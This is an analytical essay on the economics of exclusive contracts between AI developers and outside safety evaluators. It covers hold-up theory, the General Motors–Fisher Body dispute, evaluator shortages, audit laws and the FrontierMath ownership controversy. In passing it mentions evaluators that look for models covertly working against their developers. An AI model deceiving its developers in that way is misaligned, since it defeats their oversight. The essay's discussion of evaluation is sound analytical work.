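Suppose the developer could spend $1.0 million on training and secure tools for the evaluator, which would add $2.4 million to *V* and $1.0 million to *W*. Without exclusivity, the evaluator could use its new skills to bargain for better terms. The developer would gain half the difference between the two increases, or $0.7 million, which is less than it would spend, so it does not invest. If the evaluator may not serve rivals, the developer would gain half of the $2.4 million, or $1.2 million, so it invests.

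The United Shoe Machinery Corporation used a similar argument to defend its contracts with American shoe manufacturers in a 1922 antitrust case. Georgiadis describes the case, drawing on research by Masten and Snyder. United trained the manufacturers to organise production efficiently. It argued that without exclusive contracts they could apply the training to other firms' machines, so United would have less reason to provide it. Segal and Whinston's model supports the logic of this defence, since the training was also valuable outside the relationship.

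A single contract may affect both sides' investments. If the evaluator could build the test for $2.0 million, the developer could provide the training for $1.0 million, and neither investment changed the value of the other, they would get only the test without exclusivity and only the training with it. The test has a net value of $1.0 million and the training $1.4 million, so the two sides would be $0.4 million better off in total with exclusivity. If the test were worth $3.5 million to the developer, they would be better off without it.

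The evaluator would still want payment for signing. If *V* is $6 million and *W* is $4 million, as before, and only the training is at stake, the evaluator gets $5.0 million without exclusivity. With exclusivity and training it gets half of $8.4 million, or $4.2 million, so it loses $0.8 million. The developer's income after the cost of training rises from $1.0 million to $3.2 million, a gain of $2.2 million. Both would therefore gain if the developer paid the evaluator an amount between $0.8 million and $2.2 million in advance.

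### When the developer gives up its alternatives

A developer that promises to use no other evaluator corresponds to the buyer in Segal and Whinston's original model. The promise raises the evaluator's income because the developer can no longer threaten to replace it. But a bespoke test that only its builder can run is of no use to another evaluator, so the builder gains the same amount from building it with or without the promise. The higher income may keep the evaluator in business without making it build more such tests.

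A promise of exclusivity encourages work that would also help a competing evaluator. Suppose an evaluator could spend $0.8 million documenting a developer's monitoring logs and teaching its engineers how to support outside tests. This would add $2.0 million to the value of the evaluator's own work and $0.6 million to what the developer could get from a replacement. Before costs, the evaluator gains $0.7 million if the developer is free to replace it and $1.0 million if not, so it does the work only under exclusivity.

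### Selling the same test twice

In Segal and Whinston's model, the buyer deals with one seller or another, never both. This describes staff time reasonably well, since an engineer who spends June working at one developer cannot spend it at another. Tests are different because an evaluator can reuse the same test for the next client.

The evaluator no longer has to choose between the developer, to whom the test is worth $3.0 million, and the rival, to whom it is worth $1.2 million, so the rival's $1.2 million is extra income and not just a bargaining threat. Without exclusivity, the evaluator gets $1.5 million from the developer and $1.2 million from the rival. The total of $2.7 million leaves $0.7 million after the $2.0 million cost of the test. If the contract reserves the test for the developer, the evaluator would get only $1.5 million, which is less than the test costs, so it does not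 build the test.

The evaluator gets $2.7 million only if it can collect everything the test is worth to the rival. Rivals can each buy a copy of the test, so they do not have to outbid one another as they would for an engineer's time. The evaluator may therefore have to split the $1.2 million with the rival. If they split it evenly, the evaluator would get $0.6 million from the rival and $2.1 million in total, still just enough to pay for building the test.

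A developer with exclusive rights could also sell the evaluator permission to reuse the test. If the two split the full $4.2 million equally, the evaluator would again get $2.1 million. This works only if the developer will let a rival have the test. It may refuse because the tasks reveal how its internal systems work, or because it fears that wider use will let the answers leak into training data. If the second sale would cost the developer more than $1.2 million, the two sides would do better to keep the test exclusive and pay for it another way.

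Exclusive rights to a test can destroy more value than exclusive rights to staff time. In the model, reserving staff for one developer does not change who uses their time, because that developer already values it most, but reserving a test can leave a second developer untested even when running the test again would cost almost nothing. The model leaves out customers and the public, who may benefit most from seeing several developers' results on the same test.

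### How the result changes with the bargaining

De Meza and Selvaggi (2007), in *Exclusive contracts foster relationship-specific investment*, used a different account of bargaining and found that exclusivity can encourage investment specific to the two parties. Most of their analysis concerns contracts that assure a buyer of an essential input. In the working-paper version, they explain that the outcome depends partly on whether bargaining is cooperative or non-cooperative. Cooperative models assign each party a share based on what it and its possible partners could achieve. Non-cooperative models follow the offers and counter-offers, so they can include details such as who loses more by waiting.

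*Exclusive Contracts, Loss to Delay and Incentives to Invest*, a discussion paper from the Centre for Economic Policy Research, describes one way that delay can affect investment. A buyer that may deal with only one seller has more to lose from a long dispute, so the seller can insist on a larger share. This gives the seller more reason to invest, even in something that nobody else could use.

For an AI evaluator, the effect depends on whom the clause binds. Suppose a developer has promised to use no other evaluator and needs a report before a release. If the deadline raises the evaluator's share of the $3.0 million test from half to 70%, the evaluator gets $2.1 million and builds it. If the clause binds the evaluator instead, its staff may sit idle during a dispute. Its share might then fall to 40%, or $1.2 million, making it even less likely to build the test.

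An equal split therefore seems too simple for testing just before a release, when delay is very expensive for the developer. It is more reasonable when neither side is in a hurry, for example during a long review of internal monitoring.

De Meza and Selvaggi (2003) reach their result differently, by letting two customers invest. A single supplier has one unit of an input, and each customer can spend money to make better use of it. If either customer could still get the input, both may invest a little, and the investment of the one that doesn't get it is partly wasted. An exclusive contract with one customer makes the other invest less, and the first responds by investing more. In AI, the equivalent would be two developers preparing their systems for the only team with a rare skill, when that team has time to test just one. An exclusive agreement could prevent an outcome where both prepare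 badly, but it would leave one developer without that team.

Exclusive contracts can also encourage too much investment. De Meza and Selvaggi (2007) find that this may happen when the penalty for breach is unlimited, even if the parties can renegotiate. In their model, a limited payment for breach gives the best result. An evaluator would then be able to leave an exclusive agreement by paying a fixed amount, instead of being banned from leaving.

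### Did an exclusive contract create hold-up at General Motors?

In these models, an exclusivity clause weakens the bargaining position of the side it binds. If circumstances change, the other side may be able to exploit that weakness. The most disputed example is the relationship between General Motors (GM) and Fisher Body, which made car bodies.

In 1919 GM agreed to buy its closed car bodies from Fisher for ten years, as far as Fisher could supply them. The price was Fisher's cost plus 17.6%. GM also bought 60% of Fisher's shares. According to *The Acquisition of Fisher Body by General Motors* (Coase, 2000), Fisher remained free to work for other carmakers, so the exclusivity bound only GM. In 1926 GM bought the remaining 40%.

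The economist Benjamin Klein, who had co-written a 1978 paper using the case to explain hold-up, argues in *Fisher—General Motors and the Nature of the Firm* (Klein, 2000) that the contract protected Fisher's investments by preventing GM from threatening to move its business elsewhere. In his account, the contract worked well until GM's demand grew far beyond what the parties had expected. GM's vehicle production rose by 42% in 1925 and 48% in 1926, while buyers were switching from open to closed cars. Fisher's sales of closed bodies to GM roughly tripled over those two years.

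GM wanted Fisher to build a large plant beside its Buick factory in Flint, Michigan, but Fisher preferred to keep making the bodies in Detroit, 57 miles away. The contract let Fisher add 17.6% to labour and transport costs but not to capital costs, so it could add that percentage to the extra cost of loading and shipping but would have had to pay for a new plant itself. GM could not turn to another supplier because the contract had four more years to run. In Klein's view, Fisher used this to demand a large payment, which it received when GM bought the rest of the company.

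Klein accepts that Fisher had a reason to be cautious about building a plant in Flint. The plant would have been far from other carmakers, and GM could have exploited that when the contract ended in 1929. By his account, the clause had protected Fisher from hold-up by GM but also allowed Fisher to hold up GM.

Coase found no evidence that a hold-up had occurred. Fisher built most of its new plants near GM's factories, and GM paid for some of them. Fred Fisher joined GM's executive committee in 1922, and his brother Lawrence took charge of Cadillac in 1925. Coase thinks it absurd that GM would have kept promoting men who were exploiting it. He sees the argument over Flint as an ordinary disagreement, since Fisher could serve its other customers more cheaply from Detroit.

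Casadesus-Masanell and Spulber (2000) also conclude in *The Fable of Fisher Body* that the two companies' relations before 1926 showed trust rather than opportunism. They note that GM had owned 60% of Fisher since 1919. According to Klein, they also doubt that Fisher's investments were specific to GM, since Fisher's wooden-framed bodies needed less specialised equipment than the later all-metal ones.

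Klein replies that GM's 60% stake did not give it control. The shares were in a trust that could vote only if all four trustees, including Fred Fisher, agreed. Coase describes the trust the same way. But the trust expired in October 1924, before the dispute over Flint, so it does not explain why GM did not use its majority in 1925. Klein has a better answer on the location of the plants. Fisher Body added 14 plants between 1919 and 1924, 12 of them near GM, but added none near GM from then until the takeover.

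Klein later changed an important part of his account. In an extract quoted by Truth on the Market's *Klein v. Coase III* (2007), he identifies the hold-up as a 1922 change to the contract and accepts that no plants were in the wrong place. *Asset specificity and holdups* (Klein, 2009) distinguishes the threat from the way a company carries out a hold-up. Fisher could threaten not to build beside GM's factories, win better terms, and then build there after all.

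This version fits the evidence on location but weakens the case as a test of the theory. In 2000 Klein had written that the contract worked well from 1919 to 1924, but he later dated the hold-up to a year within that period. And if a successful threat leads to an efficient plant in the right place, historians cannot tell from the plant's location whether anyone made the threat. They would have to judge from the negotiations whether Fisher extracted an unfair price or asked for a reasonable return on a risky investment.

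Buying a supplier may not end the problem either. *The holdup game* (2020) quotes a 1934 description of the Fisher brothers' threat to leave GM together as "almost a hold up". By then, eight years after the takeover, GM owned the plants but still depended on the people who ran them. A developer that hired its evaluator's staff would face the same difficulty and would no longer have an outside evaluator.

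Fisher Body is therefore weak evidence that exclusive contracts cause hold-up in practice, but it shows how an exclusivity clause could cause it. GM's exclusivity would have mattered less if the price had adjusted to growth or if the contract had been shorter. The danger Klein describes came from combining a long commitment with a pricing formula that rewarded labour over capital.

An AI developer could make the same mistake. Suppose it promises all its outside testing for three years to one evaluator and pays the cost of staff time plus 20%. Each release needs $1.0 million of manual work, so the evaluator earns $0.2 million on top. The evaluator could spend $0.5 million on software that would cut the manual work to $0.4 million per release. Over three releases, this would reduce the total cost from $3.0 million to $1.7 million. But the evaluator would pay for the software, and its margin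 would fall to $0.08 million per release. It therefore has no reason to automate, and the exclusive contract prevents the developer from hiring another evaluator that would.

Coase's visits to American manufacturers in the early 1930s suggest a simpler protection. He found that customers normally paid for equipment that a supplier would use only for them. A. O. Smith made car frames with much equipment specific to GM, its main customer, and the two companies worked together harmoniously for decades without merging. If a developer pays for a custom test before the evaluator builds it, the evaluator has no sunk cost for the developer to exploit, and both remain free to work with others. They would still have to agree on who owns the test.

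## Outside options and the market for evaluators

In the formulas so far, the value of an evaluator's work to a rival developer, *W*, raised the evaluator's pay even though the evaluator never worked for the rival. This assumes that the evaluator could work for the rival while bargaining. If it can work for the rival only after ending the negotiations permanently, *W* affects its pay less, and often not at all.

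### Two ways an alternative can affect the price

Suppose a test is worth $3.0 million to a developer, and the evaluator's staff could earn $1.2 million from a rival while talks were stalled. This income, the evaluator's disagreement payoff, makes delay less costly, so the evaluator can hold out for more. If the two sides split the remaining $1.8 million equally, the evaluator is paid $2.1 million.

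An outside option is an alternative that a party can take only by ending the talks. In *An Outside Option Experiment*, Binmore, Shaked and Sutton (1989) argue that it affects the deal only if it is better than what the party would get by staying. With no alternative, the evaluator would get half of the $3.0 million, or $1.5 million. It would lose $0.3 million by leaving for the rival's $1.2 million, so the developer has no reason to believe a threat to leave and doesn't raise its offer.

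If the rival would pay $2.2 million, the evaluator would leave, so the developer has to match that sum. It doesn't have to pay more, because the evaluator has no better option. Under this rule the evaluator gets *V*/2 or *W*, whichever is larger.

| What the rival would pay | Evaluator's pay if this is a disagreement payoff | Evaluator's pay if this is an outside option |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | $1.5m | $1.5m |
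| $1.2m | $2.1m | $1.5m |
| $2.2m | $2.6m | $2.2m |

Binmore and his colleagues tested the two rules in a laboratory, where people bargained over a sum of money and one of them could leave for a fixed amount. The outside-option rule predicted the results better. The subjects knew exactly what leaving was worth, but a developer can usually only guess what a competitor would pay its evaluator.

The first rule fits a stalled negotiation. If a developer and an evaluator spend six weeks arguing about scope, the evaluator's staff can do short jobs for others in the meantime and return when the argument is over. The second rule fits a final departure, for example when an evaluator must commit the same staff to a rival for a year. Income from other clients counts under neither rule if the evaluator would receive it with or without an agreement, though it may still help an evaluator with small reserves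 survive a long dispute.

The choice of rule also changes how exclusivity affects investment. Suppose, as before, that an evaluator's work is worth $6 million to the developer and $4 million to a rival. The evaluator could spend $1.4 million on a test that makes its work worth $3 million more to the developer but no more to the rival. In Segal and Whinston's model, the evaluator gains $1.5 million from the test with or without an exclusivity clause. This exceeds the test's cost, so the evaluator builds it either way.

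If the rival is an outside option, the evaluator gets $4.0 million before it builds the test, because the rival's offer exceeds half of $6 million. With the test it gets half of $9 million, or $4.5 million, and the $0.5 million gain doesn't cover the cost of building it. If a clause bars the evaluator from serving rivals, building the test raises its pay from $3.0 million to $4.5 million, so it builds the test. The evaluator would want at least $0.9 million to sign, since it would otherwise be worse off than with no clause and no test.

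So exclusivity can encourage investment that is useful only inside the relationship, but only if the evaluator has a good alternative that requires leaving. Removing a poor alternative, such as the $1.2 million offer in the first example, changes neither the evaluator's pay nor its plans.

### What evaluators can do instead

An evaluator's most direct alternative to working with one developer is working with another. Between 20 October and 5 November 2026, METR published two reviews of parts of Anthropic's August risk report and the results of its test of OpenAI's internal monitoring, according to its list of updates. Later in November, OpenAI announced embedded assessments by METR and three other organisations: Apollo Research, which looks for models that covertly work against their developers; Transluce, a nonprofit; and Goodfire, which studies the internal workings of models.

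These engagements are short. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week pilot. According to thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, a newsletter post, Apollo will have a team of six inside OpenAI for four months. An evaluator with such a contract can soon look for another client, though some of its staff may have to wait longer, because OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* lists cooling-off periods among the protocols for the work.

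Donors can replace the money an evaluator would get from a developer. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) contrasts the $71 million committed to METR in six months with the $13.6 million it received in contributions in all of 2024. An evaluator with that much funding does not have to accept bad terms to pay its staff.

Grants also give an evaluator more control than free computing from a developer. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) examines who controls the computing, data, funding and model access that evaluations depend on. It classes a philanthropic grant as under the evaluator's control, because the funder can't withdraw it at will during the funded period, but a provider's credits as only partly so. In the 12 African evaluation projects and three international testing exercises it covers, evaluators who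 designed their own tests but did not control these resources never had more than partial independence. The sample is small and contains little commercial testing of unreleased models, but the same distinction applies to METR, which would be more likely to keep its grants than its free tokens if it fell out with OpenAI.

Governments are a smaller source of work so far. Connecticut passed a law in May 2026 for a pilot in which the state can select up to five expert-led organisations to assess AI systems against its own risk standards, according to *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026).

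An evaluator can also test public models, which any customer can use. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) uses METR's tests of such models to study abilities that could speed up AI research. Such work gives METR something useful to publish while it negotiates with a developer, so it counts toward METR's disagreement payoff.

But donors and public models are poor substitutes for the access a developer can offer. Apollo is to receive unreleased models, training data and records of how OpenAI intervened in training. No grant would buy these, and Anthropic can't supply them either. An evaluator that wants to know whether OpenAI's training encouraged a model to deceive its developer can get this access only from OpenAI. An evaluator studying deception in advanced models generally has better alternatives, because another developer's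 model might be enough.

### What developers can do instead

Developers have been widening their choice of evaluators. Anthropic is working with METR, SecureBio and Accenture's Faculty, and NDTV reported that Anthropic was in talks with others, including Hugging Face. OpenAI plans to "continue working with multiple independent third parties", according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. These organisations are only partly interchangeable. In the first phase of their work with OpenAI, Transluce is looking for gaps in the company's own tests of its models' behaviour, while METR is assessing alignment and monitoring during OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful behaviour. If Transluce withdrew, METR might have the skills to take over its work but no free staff.

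Government institutes are another alternative, and so are a developer's competitors. In August 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI published the results of running their own safety tests on each other's public models, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic and OpenAI Evaluate Safety of Each Other’s AI Models*. They relaxed some outer safeguards that would have interfered with the tests, and each reported weaknesses in the other's models. The tests did not include GPT-5, which was not available at the time. Developers may hesitate to show competitors their unreleased models, and they have even more reason to keep competitors out of their internal systems.

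A developer can also rely on its own staff. In-house testers know the systems and already have access, so they can start at once. But they cannot provide an outside opinion, which the company needs only if customers, regulators or the public insist on one.

Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told NPR that the AI companies "have all the bargaining power" and can almost dictate terms, even though evaluators are scarce and scarcity normally raises a supplier's price. This can be true if a developer can release its model without any outside test. The developer's payoff if talks fail is then high, however few evaluators there are, while the evaluator gets no access at all.

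A replacement evaluator limits the price, just as a rival client supports it. In the $3.0 million example, suppose the developer could hire another organisation that would leave it $1.8 million better off after paying the fee. That is more than the $1.5 million it would get from an equal split, so the first evaluator can't charge more than $1.2 million. If the developer promised to use no other evaluator, it would lose this limit on the price.

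### Why money has not ended the shortage

NPR estimates that there are a few dozen evaluator organisations worldwide, but this leaves out some people who could do the work. Anka Reuel, a Stanford University researcher, told NPR that academics, government agencies and civil society groups can evaluate models too. But few evaluator organisations have the skills and security for embedded work, and those that do are small. METR has fewer than 50 full-time staff, according to CNBC, so the six it placed at Anthropic are more than 12% of them.

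Staff are harder to find than money. METR's chief executive, Beth Barnes, told Business Insider that METR was struggling to hire enough researchers despite raising substantial funding. Business Standard's account of the interview, *What is METR, the US-based nonprofit evaluating frontier AI systems?*, reports that METR then had about 35 employees and was advertising salaries of up to $503,000. METR has since announced its $71 million, but the new money does not show that the shortage is over.

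METR has grown slowly. *How do you measure an AI boom?*, an April 2026 profile in The Indian Express, described it as a 30-person organisation. Vals AI, a for-profit company, grew faster, from eight employees to roughly 30 in 2026, and announced a $40 million funding round in August. But Vals AI builds tests of how models perform in particular industries, so its growth adds little to the supply of people who can examine a developer's safeguards from inside.

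Short notice makes the shortage worse. Dave Kasten of Palisade Research, a nonprofit that studies what AI systems can do, told NPR that outside evaluators often get only 10 to 14 days' notice to test a model before release. If two developers plan releases in the same two weeks, an evaluator must keep spare staff, test both models less thoroughly or turn one developer away. Each developer would then have a reason to reserve a team in advance, even if it did not want to harm the other.

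A team dedicated to one developer can therefore reduce how much testing that developer's rivals get, even if nothing bars the evaluator from serving them. The team's time is limited, and the evaluator may not be able to hire replacements at a salary it can afford. The shortage should ease if universities and companies train more people, but someone who starts training in 2026 may not be ready to lead an embedded assessment for several years.

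### Laws that create demand

Kokotajlo told NPR that changing the balance of power would take laws that require outside evaluation and specify how extensive it must be. Illinois has enacted such a law. According to Kalkar and colleagues, SB 315, which became law in July 2026, requires large frontier developers to have independent, qualified professionals audit their catastrophic-risk assessments every year from 2028.

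California's two laws mainly affect the supply of evaluators. Governor Gavin Newsom signed both in September 2026. SB 813 lets the state designate independent verification organizations (IVOs), which assess whether AI systems meet set criteria for safety and risk. Applicants must show expertise, independence and documented methods, and must obtain the designation by 2028. The law does not require developers to hire an IVO. AB 1405 requires AI auditors to register with the state by 2029.

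| Measure | Status in November 2026 | What it does to the market |
|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | Enacted; audits start in 2028 | Makes large frontier developers buy an audit every year |
| California SB 813 | Enacted; designation due by 2028 | Helps clients identify qualified evaluators, with no duty to use them |
| California AB 1405 | Enacted; registration due by 2029 | Makes auditors register |
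| EU Code of Practice | Published in 2025; voluntary | Asks developers that sign it to use outside evaluators, with exceptions |
| FRONTIER AI Act | Introduced in Congress in July 2026 | Would require an assessment by a licensed IVO every six months |

The EU code sets out a way for developers of general-purpose models to comply with the AI Act. If a model could cause large-scale harm, signatories should, under the code, have both their own staff and independent outside evaluators test it. One exception applies if the developer searches early and still can't appoint a qualified evaluator. The code also calls for evaluators to have "appropriate" access but, as Charnock and colleagues complain, doesn't define the word. So the duty may disappear where evaluators are scarce, and a developer that offers poor terms might find it easier to say that nobody suitable was available.

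A strict mandate lowers the developer's disagreement payoff. Suppose the test worth $3.0 million is also a legal requirement, and the developer would pay a $2.0 million fine if it had no audit. The two sides now gain $5.0 million by agreeing, and an evaluator with no alternative of its own gets $2.5 million instead of $1.5 million. But if another qualified auditor would do the job for $1.6 million, the first can't charge more than that, so evaluators gain most from a mandate when few of them qualify.

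Whether there will be enough evaluators depends on what an audit has to contain. If five developers each needed one audit a year from a team the size of Apollo's (six people for four months), the work would occupy ten people full-time. OpenAI's first phase uses four organisations. With four such teams for each developer, annual audits would occupy 40 people, and audits every six months would occupy 80, which is more than METR's whole staff. The estimate leaves out management, training and work for companies that build products on the models.

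Audit mandates also give evaluators better outside options. If every large developer must buy an audit, an evaluator that falls out with one can expect demand from the others. It would then lose more business by agreeing not to serve them, so it should demand more in return. The White House accord that developers signed in September 2026 may already have had a similar but weaker effect. It is voluntary, but OpenAI linked its four assessments to the accord's commitment to independent evaluation.

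### How an exclusive contract can deprive rivals of testing

A developer might sign a scarce evaluator exclusively to keep it from competitors. Economists call this foreclosure. The traditional objection is that the evaluator would demand full compensation for losing the competitors' business, which would make the scheme too expensive.

Aghion and Bolton (1987), in *Contracts as a Barrier to Entry*, showed how such a contract can still be profitable. In their model, a buyer and its existing seller agree on a price and on a fee the buyer must pay if it switches sellers. A new seller has to offer terms good enough to cover the fee, so part of its gain goes to the existing seller. The buyer and existing seller set the fee before they know the new seller's costs and may set it too high, which keeps out some sellers that could have served the buyer more cheaply.

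Their numerical example carries over to evaluators with the sides reversed. Suppose a team's work next spring is worth $1.0 million to developer A, after the team's costs. To developer B, it is worth between zero and $2.0 million, with every amount equally likely. Without a contract, B outbids A half the time and pays the team about $1.0 million. The rest of the time, A is the team's only client and can hire it for little more than its costs. On average, the team makes $0.5 million.

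A now offers the team a guaranteed $0.5 million, with an exit fee of $1.0 million if it works for B instead. The team is no worse off on average, so it needs no further compensation. B must offer $1.5 million to cover both the lost pay and the fee. If B values the team at $1.8 million, it hires the team and A collects the $1.0 million fee. If B values the team at $1.2 million, it does not hire the team, even though it would have made better use of it than A. One time in four, the fee keeps the team from working for B when B would have made better use of it. A's average gain rises from $0.5 million to $0.625 million, and B bears the loss.

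A and the team could avoid the waste by lowering the fee once B has made its offer. They may not do so if they can't tell how much B would pay, or if A wants B to go untested. The model leaves out this last motive, which is stronger if B can't release its own AI system without a report, because A then gains time in the market as well as a fee.

Where testing is voluntary, B may release without an evaluator. Losing the evaluator might even suit B, since there would be no critical report. B's customers and the public, who take no part in the negotiation, would bear most of the harm. A legal mandate to test therefore gives A more reason to foreclose B, but it also gives B more reason to pay for its own evaluator, which should attract new evaluators to the market.

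No known contract has prevented a rival developer from using an AI evaluator, and Anthropic and OpenAI currently both use METR. The risk of such exclusion is greatest in narrow specialities. If only three organisations could test whether a model helps people make a biological weapon, one exclusive contract would leave other developers with two.

### When a shared evaluator makes a mistake

Sharing evaluators avoids foreclosure, but it can spread one evaluator's errors to several developers. Several developers use Irregular, a commercial firm, to test their AI models' ability to carry out cyberattacks, and the 2026 incidents in its tests are a warning of this risk. A firm in that position reuses its methods and test environments to save money, so a fault in one of them can affect every client whose models are tested with it.

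A shared evaluator can also miss the same danger in several developers' models. Suppose two developers' models have the same weakness, and any one evaluator has a 10% chance of overlooking it. If the developers share an evaluator and a test, there is a 10% chance that the weakness goes undetected in both models. If they use two evaluators whose mistakes are unrelated, the chance is 1%. The average number of undetected weaknesses is the same in both cases, but sharing an evaluator makes the errors coincide far more often. The real gap would be smaller, because evaluators read the same research and often use the same software.

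A shared evaluator also learns faster. If it finds a fault in its test environment while working for one developer, it can correct the fault for all of them, whereas separate evaluators might each have to discover it. It can also notice when one model's result is unusual compared with the others. Exclusive contracts are an inefficient way to get variety, since each developer would still rely on a single evaluator. If two evaluators each served the same two developers, both developers would get a second opinion and neither would depend on one organisation's methods.

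### How ownership can drive clients away

An evaluator may lose its alternatives even if its contracts let it work for anyone. In June 2025 Meta agreed to invest about $14.3 billion in Scale AI for a 49% stake, and Scale's founder, Alexandr Wang, left to lead AI work at Meta. Scale mainly prepared training data for AI developers, though it also ran evaluations. The deal did not bar Scale from serving Meta's competitors.

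Some of Scale's customers left anyway. Within days of the deal, Reuters reported that Google, Scale's largest customer, planned to end the relationship. Google had expected to pay Scale about $200 million that year. Developers' orders for training data can reveal what they are working on, which made it uncomfortable to send them to a supplier half-owned by Meta. OpenAI also stopped using Scale, but said it had begun winding down the work before the deal. A month later Scale cut about 14% of its staff, and its new chief executive blamed earlier over-expansion. So the investment doesn't account for all of Scale's lost business, but Google reacted too quickly for the timing to be a coincidence.

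In terms of the model, the stake reduced *W* without an exclusivity clause. Scale could still offer its services to Google, but Google was no longer willing to buy them. Such a loss of trust is a greater risk for an evaluator than for a data supplier, because an embedded team sees a developer's weaknesses as well as its plans. If one developer bought a large stake in an evaluator, the others might refuse to admit the evaluator's staff, whatever the confidentiality terms. The investing developer would then have the evaluator almost to itself without paying for exclusivity.

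## Who owns a bespoke test and who may reuse it

A developer can get exclusive control of a test by owning it, without buying a stake in the evaluator. Payment in advance protects the evaluator from hold-up, but it doesn't settle who may see the questions or reuse them. The best-documented example is FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems that the research institute Epoch AI built with OpenAI's funding.

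### What an owner can decide

Grossman, Hart and Moore treat the owner of an asset as the party that decides every use the contract doesn't mention. If a contract says only that a developer will run a test on its next two models and that the evaluator will publish the scores, the test's owner decides whether the developer can also use the test to choose between early versions of a model, and whether a government can have a copy.

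Ownership also affects who will pay to improve the test. Suppose an evaluator could find and correct faulty questions for $0.3 million. The corrections would make the test worth $0.5 million more to the developer and bring in $0.4 million from other users. If the developer owns the test, it can use the corrected questions without paying again, and the evaluator earns nothing from the repairs. If the evaluator owns the test, it collects the $0.4 million plus $0.25 million from the developer, assuming they split the developer's gain equally, so it makes the repairs. A developer that owned the test could commission the repairs, but would first have to know the questions were faulty.

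Developers contribute to tests too, for example with confidential records or their engineers' time. If the evaluator owns the result, it can charge the developer for using a test the developer helped build, so the developer will contribute less. In Grossman and Hart's model, ownership should therefore go to the side whose investment matters more. But the model leaves out readers of a published score, who also want to know whether the developer could prepare for the test.

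### Four rights over a test

A contract can separate the right to see the questions from the rights to see the answers, test other developers' models and publish results.

A developer that sees the questions can check that they are clear and relevant. It can also hire experts to solve them or train its model on similar ones, which could raise the model's score more than its general ability. Rivals may refuse to pay for a test that a competitor has already studied, so the evaluator has less reason to build it.

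A developer that has the answers can score its own models as often as it likes, so it has less need to pay the evaluator for each run. In the comments on *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, a post on the forum LessWrong, some readers worried more about this repeated scoring than about training on the problems. A developer can measure its progress by scoring a finished model, but frequent scores for small experimental models also help it decide what to try next. If researchers keep choosing the versions that score best, they may end up with a model that suits the test even though it was never trained on the questions.

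An evaluator that may use a bespoke test on other developers' models has more potential clients, and readers can compare the results. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)*, xAI paid for a test of its Grok 4 model and supplied computing credits. Epoch signed no non-disclosure agreement and published Grok 4's score of 2% on the hardest problems. A test's owner could prevent such comparisons by refusing permission.

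The right to publish lets an evaluator build a reputation, which may be its main reward if it charges no fee. Whoever holds that right also decides which attempts count. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) describes a newer test of 68 unsolved problems. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved two in the official run, and further attempts, many with larger budgets, brought the number solved at least once to five. All the attempts cost over $220,000 in computing, compared with roughly $20,000 for the official run. Epoch reported the extra solutions but kept the score at 3%. A developer with sole control over publication could have announced 7% and left out the cost.

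### What OpenAI bought and what Epoch could not disclose

Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* describes the original arrangement with OpenAI, which agreed to provide money and technical expertise after Epoch had approached several potential funders. OpenAI commissioned and owned 300 problems. OpenAI could see all the questions and solutions, except the solutions to 50 problems that Epoch was preparing to hold back. Epoch could test any company's models and publish the results, but it needed OpenAI's written permission to share the problems with anyone else. Without that permission, a rival such as Google could get a score but couldn't practise on the problems as OpenAI could.

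Epoch announced FrontierMath in November 2024 without naming OpenAI. It had already asked for permission to name it, but received permission only around 20 December, when OpenAI presented its o3 model. OpenAI said o3 had solved just over 25% of the problems, while earlier models had solved less than 2%. Epoch then acknowledged OpenAI's support in its paper, but not that OpenAI owned the problems and could see most of the solutions. Epoch explained this in January 2025, after one of its contractors complained on LessWrong, as Fortune (2025) reported.

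More than 60 mathematicians wrote problems for the benchmark. Epoch had its contractors sign non-disclosure agreements and told them not to email the problems or work on them in online editors. The LessWrong post claimed that most contractors believed only Epoch would run the test. Tamay Besiroglu, Epoch's associate director, replied that the contract with OpenAI had barred Epoch from revealing who funded the benchmark or that OpenAI had access to the data. Epoch had told some of the mathematicians that an AI company was paying, but had not named it.

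Epoch AI later confirmed that the contract had allowed it to tell every contributor that there was a corporate sponsor. So the confidentiality terms explain why contributors did not know the sponsor's name, but not why many were unaware of any corporate sponsor. Besiroglu apologised and said that Epoch should have negotiated harder. Epoch promised to tell future contributors about industry funding and data access before they took part, and to disclose both publicly. In November 2026 its results page still disclosed OpenAI's funding and exclusive access.

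### What outsiders could check about the o3 score

Besiroglu said that OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train on the problems. An OpenAI employee went further in a statement reproduced on the Effective Altruism Forum by a user called bruce, saying that OpenAI had not trained on FrontierMath or on any data aimed at it, and had not used it to guide the development of o3. The employee also said that the company had downloaded the problems long after it fixed the training data, and had looked at o3's results only after choosing the version to announce.

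If this is accurate, OpenAI neither trained on the test nor used it to select the model. Outsiders could not confirm this without seeing OpenAI's training data and its records of internal tests. One mathematician who had contributed problems doubted that even a written promise would help, because outsiders could not tell whether OpenAI had kept it. Another commenter answered that breaking one would at least carry more legal risk.

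The held-back problems could have provided some evidence, but they were not ready. Elliot Glazer, Epoch's lead mathematician, said in January 2025 that he believed OpenAI's score but that Epoch could not vouch for the score until it had tested o3 on those problems.

The public version of o3 solved about 10% of the problems when Epoch tested it in April 2025, according to Candid.Technology. The gap was similar for the smaller o3-mini. *Don’t over-update on FrontierMath results* notes that OpenAI had reported 32%, while Epoch measured 11%. Epoch offered several possible explanations, including better software around the model, more computing power and a different selection of problems (180 in OpenAI's tests, 290 in Epoch's). The gap is therefore not evidence that OpenAI trained on the problems. But because OpenAI had the answers, it could run the test under conditions of its choice and announce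 a record four months before Epoch published its own result.

### What held-back problems can detect

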